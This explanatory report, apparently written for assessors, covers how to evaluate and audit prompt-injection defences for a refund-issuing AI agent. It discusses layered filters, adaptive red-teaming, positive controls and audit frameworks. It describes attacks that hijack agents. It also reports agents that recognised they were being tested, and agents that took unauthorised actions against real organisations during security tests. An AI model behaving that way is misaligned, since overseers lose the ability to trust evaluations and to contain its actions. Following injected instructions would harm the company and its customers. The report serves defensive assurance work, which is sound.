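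The company can also cut false alarms by checking fewer emails. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks may be a larger share of the traffic. Suppose the agent proposes a refund above $100 in response to 20,000 emails a month, 500 of which are attacks. If the filter checked only those emails and kept its original error rates, it would raise 475 real alarms and 195 false ones, so 71% of the alarms would be real. Attackers could avoid this check by asking for less, so the company would still need a limit on repeated small refunds.

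### Two layers on the same email

Now suppose the company adds a second filter, and each filter misses 5% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 0.25% of attacks get past both. That is correct only if the filters' mistakes are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two layers that receive the same input:

> share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

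Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses on the same email. (The correlation in the sample-size calculations was between variants of one template.) If ρ is 0, the second term disappears and 0.25% of attacks get through (2 or 3 of the month's 1,000). If ρ is 0.6, the share that gets through is 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475, or about 3.1%, which is 31 attacks.

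The second filter still helps, since one filter alone would miss 50 attacks. If both filters missed exactly the same attacks, ρ would be 1 and the second would catch nothing new.

An operator who has tested both filters on the same emails can count the attacks that both missed instead of using the formula. If the operator has only two separate test reports, the correlation can't be calculated, so the 0.25% is a guess.

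A second filter also adds false alarms, because either filter can flag an email. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails, independently, together they flag 1.99%, or about 19,880 emails a month. If they tend to wrongly flag the same emails, the total is lower and fewer honest customers are affected. Filters that tend to miss the same malicious emails, however, let more attacks through than they would if their misses were independent.

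The formula doesn't apply if one layer changes the text that the other receives.

### An experiment with seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether real safeguards fail together. They used two filters for unusual text, a guard model, two classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity, a prompt encouraging the model to refuse, and a program that sends the model several altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. They used Vicuna-7B as the protected model and repeated the work with Llama 2 7B. Attackers tried to obtain 100 harmful answers, in three separate runs.

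The researchers distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Shared vulnerability:** whether attackers can get the same harmful answer past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each.
- **Shared failure:** whether two safeguards miss the same prompt. The formula for two layers needs this quantity.
- **Success against the whole system:** how often attackers get past all the safeguards working together. This is what an operator needs to know.

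None of these can replace another. An attacker might obtain the same forbidden refund by sending one email past filter A and a different one past filter B, even though each filter would have stopped the email that got past the other.

For shared vulnerability, the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. When the researchers ran the same attack twice with no safeguard, the two sets of results had an average correlation of 0.62, mainly because some harmful answers are easier to obtain than others. The correlations between safeguards therefore do not by themselves show a strong tendency to fail together.

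No pair exceeded that level by more than 0.03, well within the variation between runs, so the experiment couldn't show which safeguards complement each other. It also didn't show that they fail independently, because independent failures would have given correlations near zero. Pairs that included the guard model did have correlations near zero, but the guard model blocked almost everything, leaving few failures to compare.

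To measure shared failure, the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. Two safeguards blocked none of them, so their results would match perfectly whatever their design. Two others blocked 7 and 30. With Llama 2, one of the classifiers blocked 514 prompts, which would have seemed useful to an operator who counted blocked prompts. But it gave almost no protection, because nearly all the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway.

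When the researchers attacked six of the safeguards together, leaving out the guard model, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time. The rate predicted from the single-layer tests was 47%, the share of harmful answers that attackers had obtained against all six when attacking each separately. The best single safeguard had let through 65%, so combining the six helped, but less than predicted. None of the four two-layer combinations they tested did better than its stronger layer alone.

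The full set of seven safeguards also refused more harmless prompts than expected. When the safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts led to a refusal with at least one of them. With all seven running together, the system refused 83, including 23 that had not led to a refusal with any single safeguard. Some safeguards had changed what the model or the other safeguards received.

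These percentages are a poor guide to what a company would see today. Both protected models date from 2023, the attacks were single messages meant to obtain harmful answers, and no test involved prompt injection. The harmless prompts were written as counterparts to the harmful ones, so they were probably harder to classify than ordinary mail. Llama 2 resisted so many attacks that the researchers could learn little from several comparisons.

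The result also depended on the attack. The guard model let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another, which used about a thirtieth as many attempts. But the single-layer tests underestimated both how many attacks would get through and how many requests would be refused, which is a good reason to test the assembled system.

### When an extra layer helps

More recent work shows that layers can complement each other. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) tested Oracle's own guardrail system on agents running GPT-5.6-Terra. The first layer checks what each agent reads and does, and the second checks whether the messages between agents fit their roles. Across six sets of tests, attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time with no guardrail, 7.8% with only the first layer, 21.7% with only the second and 5.1% with both.

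If the two layers had failed independently, the combined rate would have been about 6%. They did at least that well because they stopped different attacks. The first layer eliminated attacks meant to waste the agent's computing time but had almost no effect on instructions that spread from agent to agent. The second layer cut the success rate of those instructions from 24% to 12%.

The same study shows why an assessor should check whether agents can still do legitimate work. A rival guardrail called ToolSafe cut the attack success rate to 10.6%, but agents using it completed fewer legitimate tasks than the researchers' minimum standard required.

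### Testing the assembled system

An end-to-end test introduces an attack where a real attacker would and checks the final outcome. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, on a control that watches how an agent's programs use the computer. They used live agents that could execute real commands, and judged each attack by the operating system's record of what the agent had done. The control's success rate ranged from 61.1% to 100%, depending on which of four models ran the agent.

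Kashyap and colleagues' test set had 126 attack runs but only 43 harmless ones. Even if none of the 43 had failed, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate for harmless work would have been 6.7%. To support its claim that the filter blocks at most 1 harmless email in 1,000, the refund company needs to test about 3,000 independent harmless emails with none wrongly blocked.

For the refund agent, the tester sends emails and attachments by the normal mail route to a copy of the system, with every layer on and set up as in live use. A dummy payment service records what the agent pays. The tester counts the forbidden refunds that go through and the legitimate ones that fail. Repeating the test with all the guardrails off shows how much they contribute together, and switching them off one at a time shows whether each prevents enough forbidden refunds to justify its false alarms.

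An assessor should ask the operator for:

- **End-to-end results:** attacks and harmless requests run against the assembled system, and against the same system with one layer off at a time.
- **Alarm volumes:** alarms per week from each layer, how many of them staff investigated and confirmed, and the number of attacks assumed in any precision figure.
- **Thresholds in force:** the current settings and exemptions, the harmless messages used to choose the settings, and a dated list of changes with the reason for each.
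- **Losses to legitimate users:** emails wrongly blocked, refunds delayed or refused by mistake, and complaints, broken down by language and type of request.

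## Requiring red-team evidence

The nightly suite tests the refund agent's filter only against attackers who never adjust. In adaptive red-teaming, people or programs attack a system and adjust each new attack based on how the system responded to earlier ones. An assessor should ask for evidence from such testing for any control that outsiders can probe repeatedly. But a red team may fail because the control is sound or because the testers were weak, and the assessor needs a way to tell which.

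### Fixed tests and adaptive ones

A defence can score very well against attacks that never change. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to ignore instructions planted in the material they read. On one model, this cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the agent completed more of its legitimate tasks while under attack. The paper's threat model covers only attackers who don't tailor their text to the defended model, so the success rate could be much higher for attackers who do.

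The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how large the difference can be. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes AgentDojo tests of an agent running on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on held-out tasks, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

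The model had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor, so a company that used only the fixed test would have recorded a clear improvement. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that they weren't designed for. The model dates from October 2024, and neither percentage describes current agents.

More recent work found a smaller gap. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defences on two small open models, first with fixed attacks and then with six programs that revised their attacks after seeing the results. For each defence, they recorded the success rates of the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack. On one model, the average across defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on the other it rose by 11.5 percentage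 points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that had done best on the fixed test.

Adaptation may not explain the whole rise. The fixed test had 420 cases, but adaptive attacks take so many resources to run that the researchers used them on only 40, chosen because the models were vulnerable on those cases. Not every defence fails, either. The researchers' own defence kept the success rate of each of the six adaptive attacks below 10%, although a test by outsiders would be better evidence that it works.

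How long the attackers keep trying also matters. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, gave a model three secrets to protect and used an AI attacker to try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. They compared nine configurations, one with no defence. After 25 rounds, only the undefended model had leaked all three secrets, although most of the defences had begun to leak. They then let the attacker continue for up to 500 rounds. Five defences reached the threshold for a critical leak, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. Each failed suddenly after leaking little or nothing for a long time.

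A fixed rule that blocks any reply containing the protected text allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, whether used alone or with all the other defences. When the researchers removed it from the full combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted text, but only fragments of it.

The result for the fixed rule is encouraging, but the scorer also looked for copies of the protected text, so it might have missed the same leaks as the rule. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and their paper recommends its product.

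### When a failed attack is evidence

Suppose a red team spends a week on the refund agent and obtains nothing. To decide what this proves, Kaur uses two probabilities: the chance that the team's campaign would succeed if the control were unacceptably weak, and the chance that it would succeed if the control were sound. What matters is the gap between them. The evidence from failed campaigns is:

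> bits = number of campaigns × log₂[(1 − chance of success if sound) / (1 − chance of success if weak)]

A bit is a unit of evidence. Each bit in the control's favour halves the odds that it is weak, so three bits divide the odds by eight.

If a red team would beat a weak control in 90% of campaigns and a sound one in 10%, a failed campaign is nine times as likely against a sound control (90%) as against a weak one (10%). One failure therefore gives 3.17 bits of evidence that the control is sound. If a second team would also beat the weak control 90% of the time but would beat the sound one 85% of the time, its failures are only one and a half times as likely against the sound control (15%) as against the weak one (10%). Five failed campaigns by the second team give 2.92 bits, less than one by the first.

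| Chance of beating a weak control | Chance of beating a sound one | Failed campaigns | Bits | Probability that the control is weak, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 0 | 50% |

Kaur chose these chances to illustrate the calculation and did not measure them on real teams. They show why a testing firm's claim that it breaks into nearly everything should not impress an assessor. When such a firm fails to break in, bad luck explains the failure almost as well as a sound control does. When it succeeds, the company being tested learns of a weakness it should fix, but little about whether its control is worse than an acceptable one.

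A red team that can tell weak controls from sound ones can provide useful evidence with few campaigns. By Kaur's calculation, if a team succeeds against weak controls 90% of the time and sound ones 10% of the time, one failed campaign provides as much evidence that a control is sound as about 4,400 clean, independent prompts in a fixed test. That test has to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

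Adaptive tests should be counted by campaign. An expert who sends 100 emails, basing each on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial has to start again without using anything learned in the first, and preferably a different person should run it. Deep and colleagues' 15,000 attacks on the fixed rule came from six campaigns. None succeeded, which gives an upper confidence bound of 39% on the chance that such a campaign succeeds. A better reason to trust the rule is that anyone can read it and work out what it will block.

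The conditions of the test affect both probabilities. The refund company's claim concerns outsiders who send up to 20 emails. Testers who can send 2,000 and read the filter's settings may get past the filter even if the claim is true. Extra access is still useful for finding and fixing weaknesses, but the company should keep those tests separate and use only campaigns that follow the threat model as evidence for or against the claim.

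### Checking the testers with a weakened control

The company can measure a team's chance of beating a weak control by having the team attack one. Kaur calls a reference system like this, with a known weakness, a positive control. According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build such systems, but almost none report how often their testers beat them. Without that figure, nobody can tell how strongly a failed attack on the real system suggests that it is secure.

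For the refund agent, the check could run as follows:

1. Someone outside the red team copies the system and weakens the filter just enough that the company would refuse to use it. Switching the filter off would make the exercise too easy.
2. The testers receive this copy and an unaltered one, without learning which is which.
3. Different testers run separate campaigns against each copy, with the same time and number of emails, and share no notes.
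4. The assessor counts the campaigns that obtained a forbidden refund from each copy.

Suppose that 9 of 10 campaigns beat the weakened copy and none of 10 beat the unaltered one. With so few campaigns, the testers' true chance of beating the weakened copy could be as low as 61%. Even then, assuming they would beat a sound filter 10% of the time, the ten failures are strong evidence, about 12 bits, that the live filter has no weakness like the planted one. If the testers had beaten the weakened copy in only two of ten campaigns, the same ten failures would give about 2.5 bits, assuming a 5% chance of beating a sound filter.

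The chance of beating a sound control is harder to measure, because the company would need a control it already knew to be sound. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible figure, which is cautious because it gives the failed campaigns less weight.

The result also depends on which weakness someone plants. Testers who quickly notice a loosened threshold may never think to try attachments, so it helps to prepare several weakened copies, each with a different fault.

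Beating a weakened copy shows only a minimum of skill. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. So a team's success against a weak filter is a poor guide to whether it could have beaten a strong one.

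In the same contest, the number of successful attacks differed sharply from model to model, and a buyer could use that difference to choose between them. Knowing only whether any attack succeeded would not help, because participants found at least one against every model.

An agent may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It might be more careful with the copy of the live system than with the weakened copy, and the testers' failure would then be weaker evidence than the check suggests. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this. Test orders and customer names should therefore look real without containing anyone's actual data.

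### What the report must state

An assessor usually sees the red team's report and not the test itself. The report should state:

- the threat model and what counted as a successful attack, both written before the test;
- what the testers could see and change, and what they knew about the filter;
- the testers' experience with similar systems, who paid them, and whether any of them helped to build this one;
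- the hours worked, the number of campaigns and the attempts in each, with the computing budget if AI did the attacking;
- the rule for stopping;
- the version and settings of every component, with any changes made during the test;
- how often the same testers beat a weakened control;
- all findings, including partial successes, and the number of campaigns that found nothing;
- what the company fixed, and the results of testing it again.

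A red team needs independence as well as skill. The engineers who built the filter may know its weaknesses best, but they have reasons not to look for them. Kaur argues that better methods cannot remove this conflict of interest, and recommends that outsiders also judge whether the test's design could support the claim. An outside firm that hopes for repeat business has a conflict too, which is another reason to ask how well it did against the weakened copy.

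AI attackers can do more with a larger computing budget. AISI found that raising the computing limit in agent tests changed the capabilities it measured. A report that an AI attacker failed therefore means little unless it includes the computing limit.

Testers should fix the stopping rule in advance. If they stop at the first successful attack, the company may fix that weakness and never learn of others. Stopping when nothing seems to be happening may miss a late failure. AISI offers a free tool that ends a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough, which can save money when the cases are independent. The tool could mislead testers in an adaptive campaign, because the defences in Deep and colleagues' study gave stable, near-zero results for dozens or hundreds of rounds before they failed.

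The report should give results for each goal the attackers pursued as well as an average. CAISI's attacks achieved five harmful goals 57% of the time on average, but the success rate was low for the goal of stealing and deleting a user's files, which would have done great damage. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. The report should also include partial successes, because they can be a warning. In Deep and colleagues' tests, harmless parts of the protected text usually leaked before the secrets did. A refund agent that promises a forbidden refund but doesn't pay it is also a partial success, even though the company has lost nothing.

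Retests are easy to do badly. Suppose 3 of 40 campaigns against filter 3.2 obtain a forbidden refund, and the company responds by releasing filter 3.3. If it resends the emails from those three campaigns and the new filter blocks them, it has learned only that 3.3 blocks those emails. The 37 failed campaigns tested 3.2, so the testers need to run new campaigns against 3.3. If they run ten and all fail, the upper confidence bound on the success rate is still 26%. The testers can add the successful emails to the nightly suite to detect whether a later change reopens the same weakness.

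### Expert testers and automated tests

A fixed automated suite costs little and runs the same way every time. If the refund company changes the filter on Tuesday and the score falls that night, the change is the likely cause. No expert team could check every change so quickly, and expert exercises are hard to compare because different people try different things.

Experts are most useful for finding weaknesses that nobody has thought to include in a test suite. CAISI argues that contests between human attackers better indicate how a system will withstand determined adversaries, particularly once models resist known attacks. A person who understands refunds may also notice a gap in the policy that a program written to test filters would miss. But experts are expensive, and a few campaigns produce only a small number of trials.

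Programs can adapt too, as those used by He and by Deep did. They can run far more campaigns than people can, though this sometimes takes a lot of resources, as the 40 cases from He and colleagues show. They use only the search methods their designers gave them. Assessors should check these programs against a weakened control as carefully as they would check human testers.

In its early days as the AI Safety Institute, the UK institute ran automated assessments of what a model could do, then used the results to direct its experts to the areas most worth their time. The refund company could do something similar by running the fixed suite every night and an adaptive program on each new version. It could hold an expert exercise before the agent first handles money and after any major change, such as a higher refund ceiling. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate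 (ASD), recommends regular red-teaming. ASD (2026) also advises organisations to give agents more autonomy only as their assurance measures mature.

Whether experts are worth their fee depends on the losses they might prevent. If a payment limit caps the company's losses at $1,000 a month, a $30,000 exercise would take two and a half years to pay for itself, even if it stopped every loss. If the agent can issue a single refund of $50,000, preventing one such refund would more than cover the cost.

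### Containing the test

A red team tries to make a system do harm and sometimes succeeds. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, explains how to keep that harm inside the test. It is for organisations that test AI for cyber security work, especially where agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have reduced a model's safeguards. It does not cover live systems. A refund agent is less dangerous to test, but it has tools and credentials, and a program that attacks it may have more.

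ASD advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also advises them to limit the agent's permissions, give it short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, monitor what it does, and test the emergency shutdown. ASD warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. For example, an agent told not to contact real customers could still email them unless its outgoing mail is blocked.

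For the refund company, the copy needs invented customers, a dummy payment service, and passwords that work only on the copy and expire when the session ends. The attacking program also needs limits, since it may be more capable than the program it attacks. Someone with the authority to stop the test should watch it, and should have practised stopping it.

Even specialists have failed to keep security tests from affecting outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security challenge that the institute ran 122 times, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In the same month, according to METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity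 test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

AISI had allowed internet access during tests because real attackers have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming them, it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design.

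Containment makes a test less realistic. If the refund company cuts off outgoing mail, the testers can't see the agent's replies, although the claim assumes that attackers can. The company could instead deliver the replies to a mailbox inside the test environment. If it has to remove a route, such as links to outside websites, the red-team report should name the route, and the assessor should not count the test as evidence about attacks that use it.

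## Auditing the control and its tests

A red team attacks a copy of the refund agent for a few weeks. An auditor has to find out what the live agent and its filter did over the whole quarter that the company's claim covers, and whether the nightly suite would have revealed a problem. Much of the evidence is in the history of the filter's settings, the habits of the staff who handle alarms and the records of individual emails, rather than on the dashboard.

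### Examining, interviewing and testing

NIST's current guide to assessing security controls, *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022), offers three methods: examining documents, settings and activities; interviewing people; and testing how something behaves. It replaced a 2014 edition that older audit plans may still cite.

For each method, the assessor chooses a depth (how rigorous and detailed the work is) and a coverage (how much of the system it includes). NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* describes basic, focused and comprehensive levels of each. It accompanies worked examples for an earlier edition, and NIST says assessors can still use those examples as a model. At basic depth, an assessor reads a document for required content and obvious errors. At comprehensive depth, the analysis must give good grounds for confidence that the document is correct, complete and consistent. Basic coverage uses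 a representative sample, focused coverage adds specific items that matter to the question, and comprehensive coverage makes the sample larger still.

Depth and coverage can differ. An assessor could skim all 40 changes to the refund filter or study four of them line by line. NIST doesn't expect anyone to use every method on every control, so a plan for the refund agent might look like this:

| What to assess | Method | Depth | Coverage |
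|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings and change history | Examine | Comprehensive | Comprehensive: every change in the quarter |
| Staff who handle alarms | Interview | Focused | Focused: people from each shift, and anyone who can exempt a sender |
| Past emails, from arrival to log | Examine | Comprehensive | Focused: 25 random emails and the 10 largest refunds |
| The live route | Test | Focused | Basic: a few emails by each route |

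NIST also advises assessing some controls first because their results affect later assessments. For an AI security control, the assessor should start by finding out who can edit the logs and the change history. If the engineers who run the filter can delete log entries, a log that shows no problems is weak evidence that the filter works.

The assessor watches someone retrieve the settings from the live filter and compares them with those the company recorded on 1 January. Each later change should have a date, a reason, a test result and an approver other than its author. The assessor then compares the list of changes with a record the filter team can't edit, such as the deployment system's history.

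Suppose the history shows an unlisted change in which someone loosened the filter's threshold on the evening of Friday 12 February and restored it on Monday morning. The nightly suite ran three times in between and passed each time, because its attacks were obvious enough for the looser filter to catch. The company's claim covers only the settings it recorded on 1 January, so the assessor should report the weekend as a lapse even if no attacker took advantage of it.

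Interviews can reveal practices that nobody has written down. A clerk might explain that when customers complain about blocked emails, the team forwards those emails straight to the agent, bypassing the filter. That route probably doesn't appear in any diagram. The assessor should speak to staff without their manager and ask what they did with a particular alarm, since people tend to answer general questions by describing the official procedure. FedRAMP recommends that assessors discuss decisions with a provider's experts and then do their own research to test what they hear. If an analyst says every alarm gets three minutes of attention, the closing times in the alarm records should be consistent with that.

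The assessor also follows individual emails through the system. Security teams know what an agent is allowed to do, but Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent*, asks whether they can prove what it did. For one email to the refund agent, the proof would consist of:

1. the mail server's record of the sender, the time and any attachments;
2. the filter's verdict, with its version, its threshold and the parts of the email it read;
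3. the text and documents the agent received;
4. the agent's request to the payment service, and the service's checks on the order's owner and the refund ceiling;
5. the payment, if there was one, with its amount and recipient;
6. log entries that link all of these and whose times make sense.

The assessor should also trace some payments back to their source, because tracing emails forwards can't reveal a refund that didn't come from a screened email. For example, the agent might have issued a refund after another program sent it an old message directly.

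Tracing a past email counts as examination. To test the live route, the assessor gets the company's permission, writes down what should happen, and then sends a new email. For example, the assessor could use two test accounts to repeat the boundary test for another customer's order, and check that the log records both the filter's verdict and the payment service's refusal. A few such emails show whether the live system is connected as the company says, but they provide almost no information about the filter's detection rate.

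### FedRAMP and automated evidence

FedRAMP has built 20x, its newer route to certification, around automated evidence. The refund company's assessor can borrow from the 20x rules, though the company doesn't have to follow them because it doesn't sell cloud services to the American government.

In April 2025, FedRAMP's *RFC-0006 20x Phase One Key Security Indicators* argued that machines could continuously do most of the assessment of a simple cloud service. It proposed replacing long written descriptions of controls with short statements, such as that the provider encrypts all network traffic. A program can often check such a statement against technical settings. FedRAMP also argued that automatically producing and reviewing documents would not be enough to meet its legal duty to automate assessments.

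True-or-false statements suit the ceiling on refunds, which is either in force or not, better than they suit the filter. A program can confirm that the filter is on, but someone has to decide what share of missed attacks is acceptable.

A pilot of the new route put more weight on the tests. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required assessors to judge whether the provider's automated and human checks were effective, complete and trustworthy, and whether they covered every part of the service. Assessors could not rely on screenshots, copies of settings or other static output, except when judging the process that produced it. A screenshot of the refund company's dashboard shows only what the dashboard displayed at one moment, but an assessor could compare it with the stored results to check whether the dashboard reports them accurately.

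The pilot also required providers to treat a failure of the testing process as a vulnerability. Under that rule, the refund company would have to investigate and fix the problem if the suite didn't run one night, even if it found no failures on the other nights.

FedRAMP required providers to complete automated checks at least every 7 days or every 3 days, apparently for the Low and Moderate levels respectively, depending on how much harm a breach of the service could do. It had not yet set a limit for the High level but told providers to plan for more frequent checks. Checks that could not be automated had to be done at least every three months. If the refund filter broke just after a check, about 100 attacks could arrive before the next check on a 3-day cycle, and about 230 on a 7-day cycle. The company runs its test suite every night, which is more frequent than either cycle, but this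 helps only with faults the suite can detect.

FedRAMP's new assessment rules for Class C certification, published on 24 June 2026, require providers to supply evidence that their security measures are both implemented and effective. An independent assessor must check both at least once a year by reviewing the measures themselves at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate. For the refund filter, that would mean reading the code that decides what happens to an email when the filter times out. The rules took effect on 4 July 2026 for providers seeking certification. They apply from 1 January 2027 to providers that already have it, with a grace period until their first independent assessment started after that date.

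Some of the pilot's requirements are missing from these rules or appear in a weaker form:

| Pilot | June 2026 assessment rules for Class C |
|---|---|
| Assessors must assess the processes that check the controls | No separate duty; assessors must check the measures and their effects |
| Assessors must not rely on static output, with one exception | A note tells assessors not to simply review documentation or screenshots |
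| Automated checks every 7 or 3 days | No such cycle |
| Providers must include the assessor's results in their authorisation data without modification | Providers may change the presentation but not the meaning |
| Assessors must not recommend for or against authorisation | No such ban; assessors must summarise the results, including failures and disputes |

These rules cover only independent assessments of Class C services, and FedRAMP may set testing cycles elsewhere. A provider that says the 3-day cycle does or does not still apply should cite the current rule and its class.

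A FedRAMP certification would not show that the refund filter stops attacks. The indicators in the 2025 proposal covered things such as encryption, logins and backups, but not malicious instructions to an AI agent.

### Auditing the nightly suite

The pilot's requirement to assess the checking process is worth keeping, even if FedRAMP has dropped it. Planted failures show whether the refund company's test suite can detect a problem. The auditor also needs to know whether the suite ran every night, whether anyone could alter the results and whether the tests covered the whole system.

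The claim covers 90 nights, so the scheduler's own log should show 90 runs with 600 results each. If the dashboard shows 87 green nights, the auditor should find out what happened on the other three. The auditor should also check the suite's change history. If the suite had 32 attack templates in January and has 30 in March, the auditor should run the two removed templates against the live filter's current version.

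For coverage, the auditor compares the routes the suite uses with the list of every route to the agent's model and the payment service.

An operator can also mislead an assessor with true results by choosing which ones to report. Suppose the filter misses 0.5% of attacks. It has about a 5% chance of blocking every email in a set of 600 independent attacks. If the operator tries 20 different sets, the chance of at least one perfect score is 64%. An assessor who sees only that set will think the filter is better than it is.

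The auditor should therefore ask for every run, including abandoned ones, and check their number against a source the filter team doesn't control, such as the bills for computing time. The same applies to outside tests. If the company paid for three red-team exercises but presents only one report, the auditor needs the other two.

### Sampling days from the log

An audit of a whole year usually relies on samples. According to *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, auditors who report on a period do their fieldwork on a sample of days within it.

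Suppose an auditor chooses 60 days at random from a year of the refund agent's logs. A day counts as a lapse if the filter was off, had the wrong settings or let any email through unscreened. The auditor finds no lapses. The formula for a clean run gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the share of days with a lapse:

> 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

That is about 18 days in the year. The formula assumes the period is much longer than the sample, so its result is slightly too high here. An exact calculation for a sample of 60 days out of 365 gives 16 days. If the filter had been off for those 16 days, more than 500 attacks would have reached the agent unscreened.

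A sample of 60 days would cover two thirds of the 90 days in the company's claim. If the sample contained no lapses, the exact upper bound would be only 2 days with lapses.

Smaller samples provide much weaker evidence. Openlane's *Audit Principles and Concepts*, a software vendor's documentation, describes an auditor who checks how a company handled five departing employees. If all five cases are in order, the auditor concludes that the control operated effectively all year. By the same formula, the upper bound on the failure rate is 45%. The five cases therefore give little support for that conclusion, though the auditor may have other reasons for confidence.

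In Openlane's example, one bad case out of five would make the control ineffective. For the refund agent, one lapse in 60 days would raise the bound to 7.7%, and the auditor should find out why it happened. An engineer's mistake on one afternoon may be unlikely to recur, but if the filter lets mail through whenever traffic is heavy, the auditor should look at every busy day.

The bounds apply only if the auditor chooses the days at random from the whole period. The company should not suggest the days or learn them in advance, because it could then tidy the records.

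A program can run some checks for every day of the year, such as comparing the number of emails that reached the agent with the number of verdicts the filter recorded. If the agent received 33,400 emails on one day and the filter recorded 31,900 verdicts, at least 1,500 emails reached the agent without a recorded verdict. FedRAMP says that many modern cloud services with effective automation don't need sampling, but it requires those that use samples to document and explain them. The refund auditor could run the count for every day and use the 60 sampled days for work that takes judgement, such as reading why staff exempted a sender.

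If one fault stopped both the filter and the logging, the log would contain no errors for that day. The auditor should therefore count any day with a gap in the log as unresolved until another record shows what happened. Even a year without a lapse would show only that the filter ran as configured, and a filter can do that while missing half of all attacks.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

The refund company's customers, or the vendor of its filter, may offer a SOC 2 report as evidence. An accountant issues it on a service company's controls over security and sometimes over other matters, such as availability or privacy. Like a SOC 1 report, it is either Type 1, which covers the design of the controls on a given date, or Type 2, which also covers their operation over a period. *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, from Wolf & Company, another audit firm, gives 12 months as the common period, with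 a range of six to 18 months. It advises readers of a Type 1 report to ask why the company chose that type and whether a Type 2 report will follow.

For a Type 1 report on the refund filter, the auditor would need evidence that the filter existed on the chosen date and that its design suited its purpose. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would also need records from across the period. Both reports start from the company's own description of its system. In a Type 2 report that the Cloud Security Alliance has published, the auditor assesses whether the controls "stated in the description" gave reasonable assurance that the organisation met its service commitments. If the refund company's description mentions passwords and backups but not the email filter, the auditor may never have looked at it. A company that has promised its customers little can also meet its commitments with weak controls.

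The period matters too. A Type 2 report on 2026 can't show how filter 3.2 operated between January and March 2027.

A Type 2 SOC 2 report describes the auditor's tests and their results. The description can show whether the auditor tried to get an attack past the filter or only checked that the filter was on, but readers who look only for a pass may overlook it. A SOC 2 report is not a certification, according to Journal of Accountancy, the magazine of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that created the SOC framework. The magazine also explains that an auditor's report provides useful information but does not relieve the customer of responsibility.

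Under FedRAMP's 2025 proposal, a recent Type 2 audit was one way to qualify for the pilot, but providers that had one still had to show that they met the security indicators.

### Standards written for AI

In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* for companies that build applications on AI models. The guidelines tell auditors to check whether a SOC 2 report or similar document included AI risks in its scope. They also call for independent audits at least once a year, and for new or updated ones after significant changes.

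Auditors should review an input filter's documentation and technical measures, including how the filter handles attacks in several languages and in formats other than text. They should confirm that red teams test the application periodically and that the company uses the findings to improve the filter. Evidence for the refund agent would include red-team reports, records of each fix with an owner and a date, and figures such as the share of prompts the filter rejects.

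These steps address the refund agent's risks much more directly than a general security audit does. But the steps on input filters don't set a maximum failure rate or the number of attacks a test should include, so two auditors could follow them and accept filters of very different quality. Auditors should therefore test the filters against the company's written claim, which does include a failure rate.

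AIUC-1 is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, added the standard to its product in September 2026 and presents it as independent assurance for agents. AICPA has also developed an assurance certification for AI systems and agents with the Underwriting Company. Journal of Accountancy reports that the certification is being piloted and is expected to launch fully in early 2027.

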